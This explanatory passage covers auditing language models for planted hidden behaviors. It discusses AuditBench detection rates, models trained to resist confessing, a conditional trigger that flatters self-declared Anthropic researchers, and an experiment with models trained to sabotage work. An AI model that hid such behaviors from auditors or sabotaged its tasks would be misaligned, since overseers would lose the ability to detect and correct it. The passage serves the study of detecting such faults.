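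The way the team had planted a behavior mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors. On the harder group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A detection rate therefore depends partly on how the behavior was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

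Anthropic's seven out of ten can't be compared with AuditBench's 35.5%, for the reasons Chouldechova and colleagues give. Anthropic's figure is a share of behaviors and AuditBench's is a share of runs, and the behaviors, models and agents all differed. Neither figure comes from a generator trained with reinforcement learning, since both agents were language models working from instructions. AuditBench's investigator must also describe the behavior, while a generator only has to provoke it. In some runs the investigator saw clear evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For example, summaries of one model's conversations described enthusiasm that grew as the conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

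To adapt the method to a generator, a developer could train several copies of the recipe assistant to suggest nuts under different conditions, such as when the user mentions a picnic or writes in French, and then count how many of these conditions appear among the generator's successful tests. Conditional weaknesses are hard to find. One AuditBench behavior was to give only positive feedback if the user claimed to be a researcher at Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model. When it was given simulated user messages, which often mentioned Anthropic, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

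The count can also give a rough estimate of how many natural weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose the generator finds six of ten planted weaknesses, along with nine that nobody planted. If natural weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, the generator has found about 60% of them, so there are about 15 in total and about six remain. If natural weaknesses are harder to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues suspect, more than six remain.

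A developer also needs copies without planted faults, because a tester who suspects every model will find every planted fault. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, a human auditor working with an automated agent examined five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage its work. The auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97% for those three and below 50% for the two benign models. This result is correct, but the sample is small. Someone who knew that three models had been trained to sabotage could guess which three with a one in ten chance of being right. The three models also did not conceal their sabotage.
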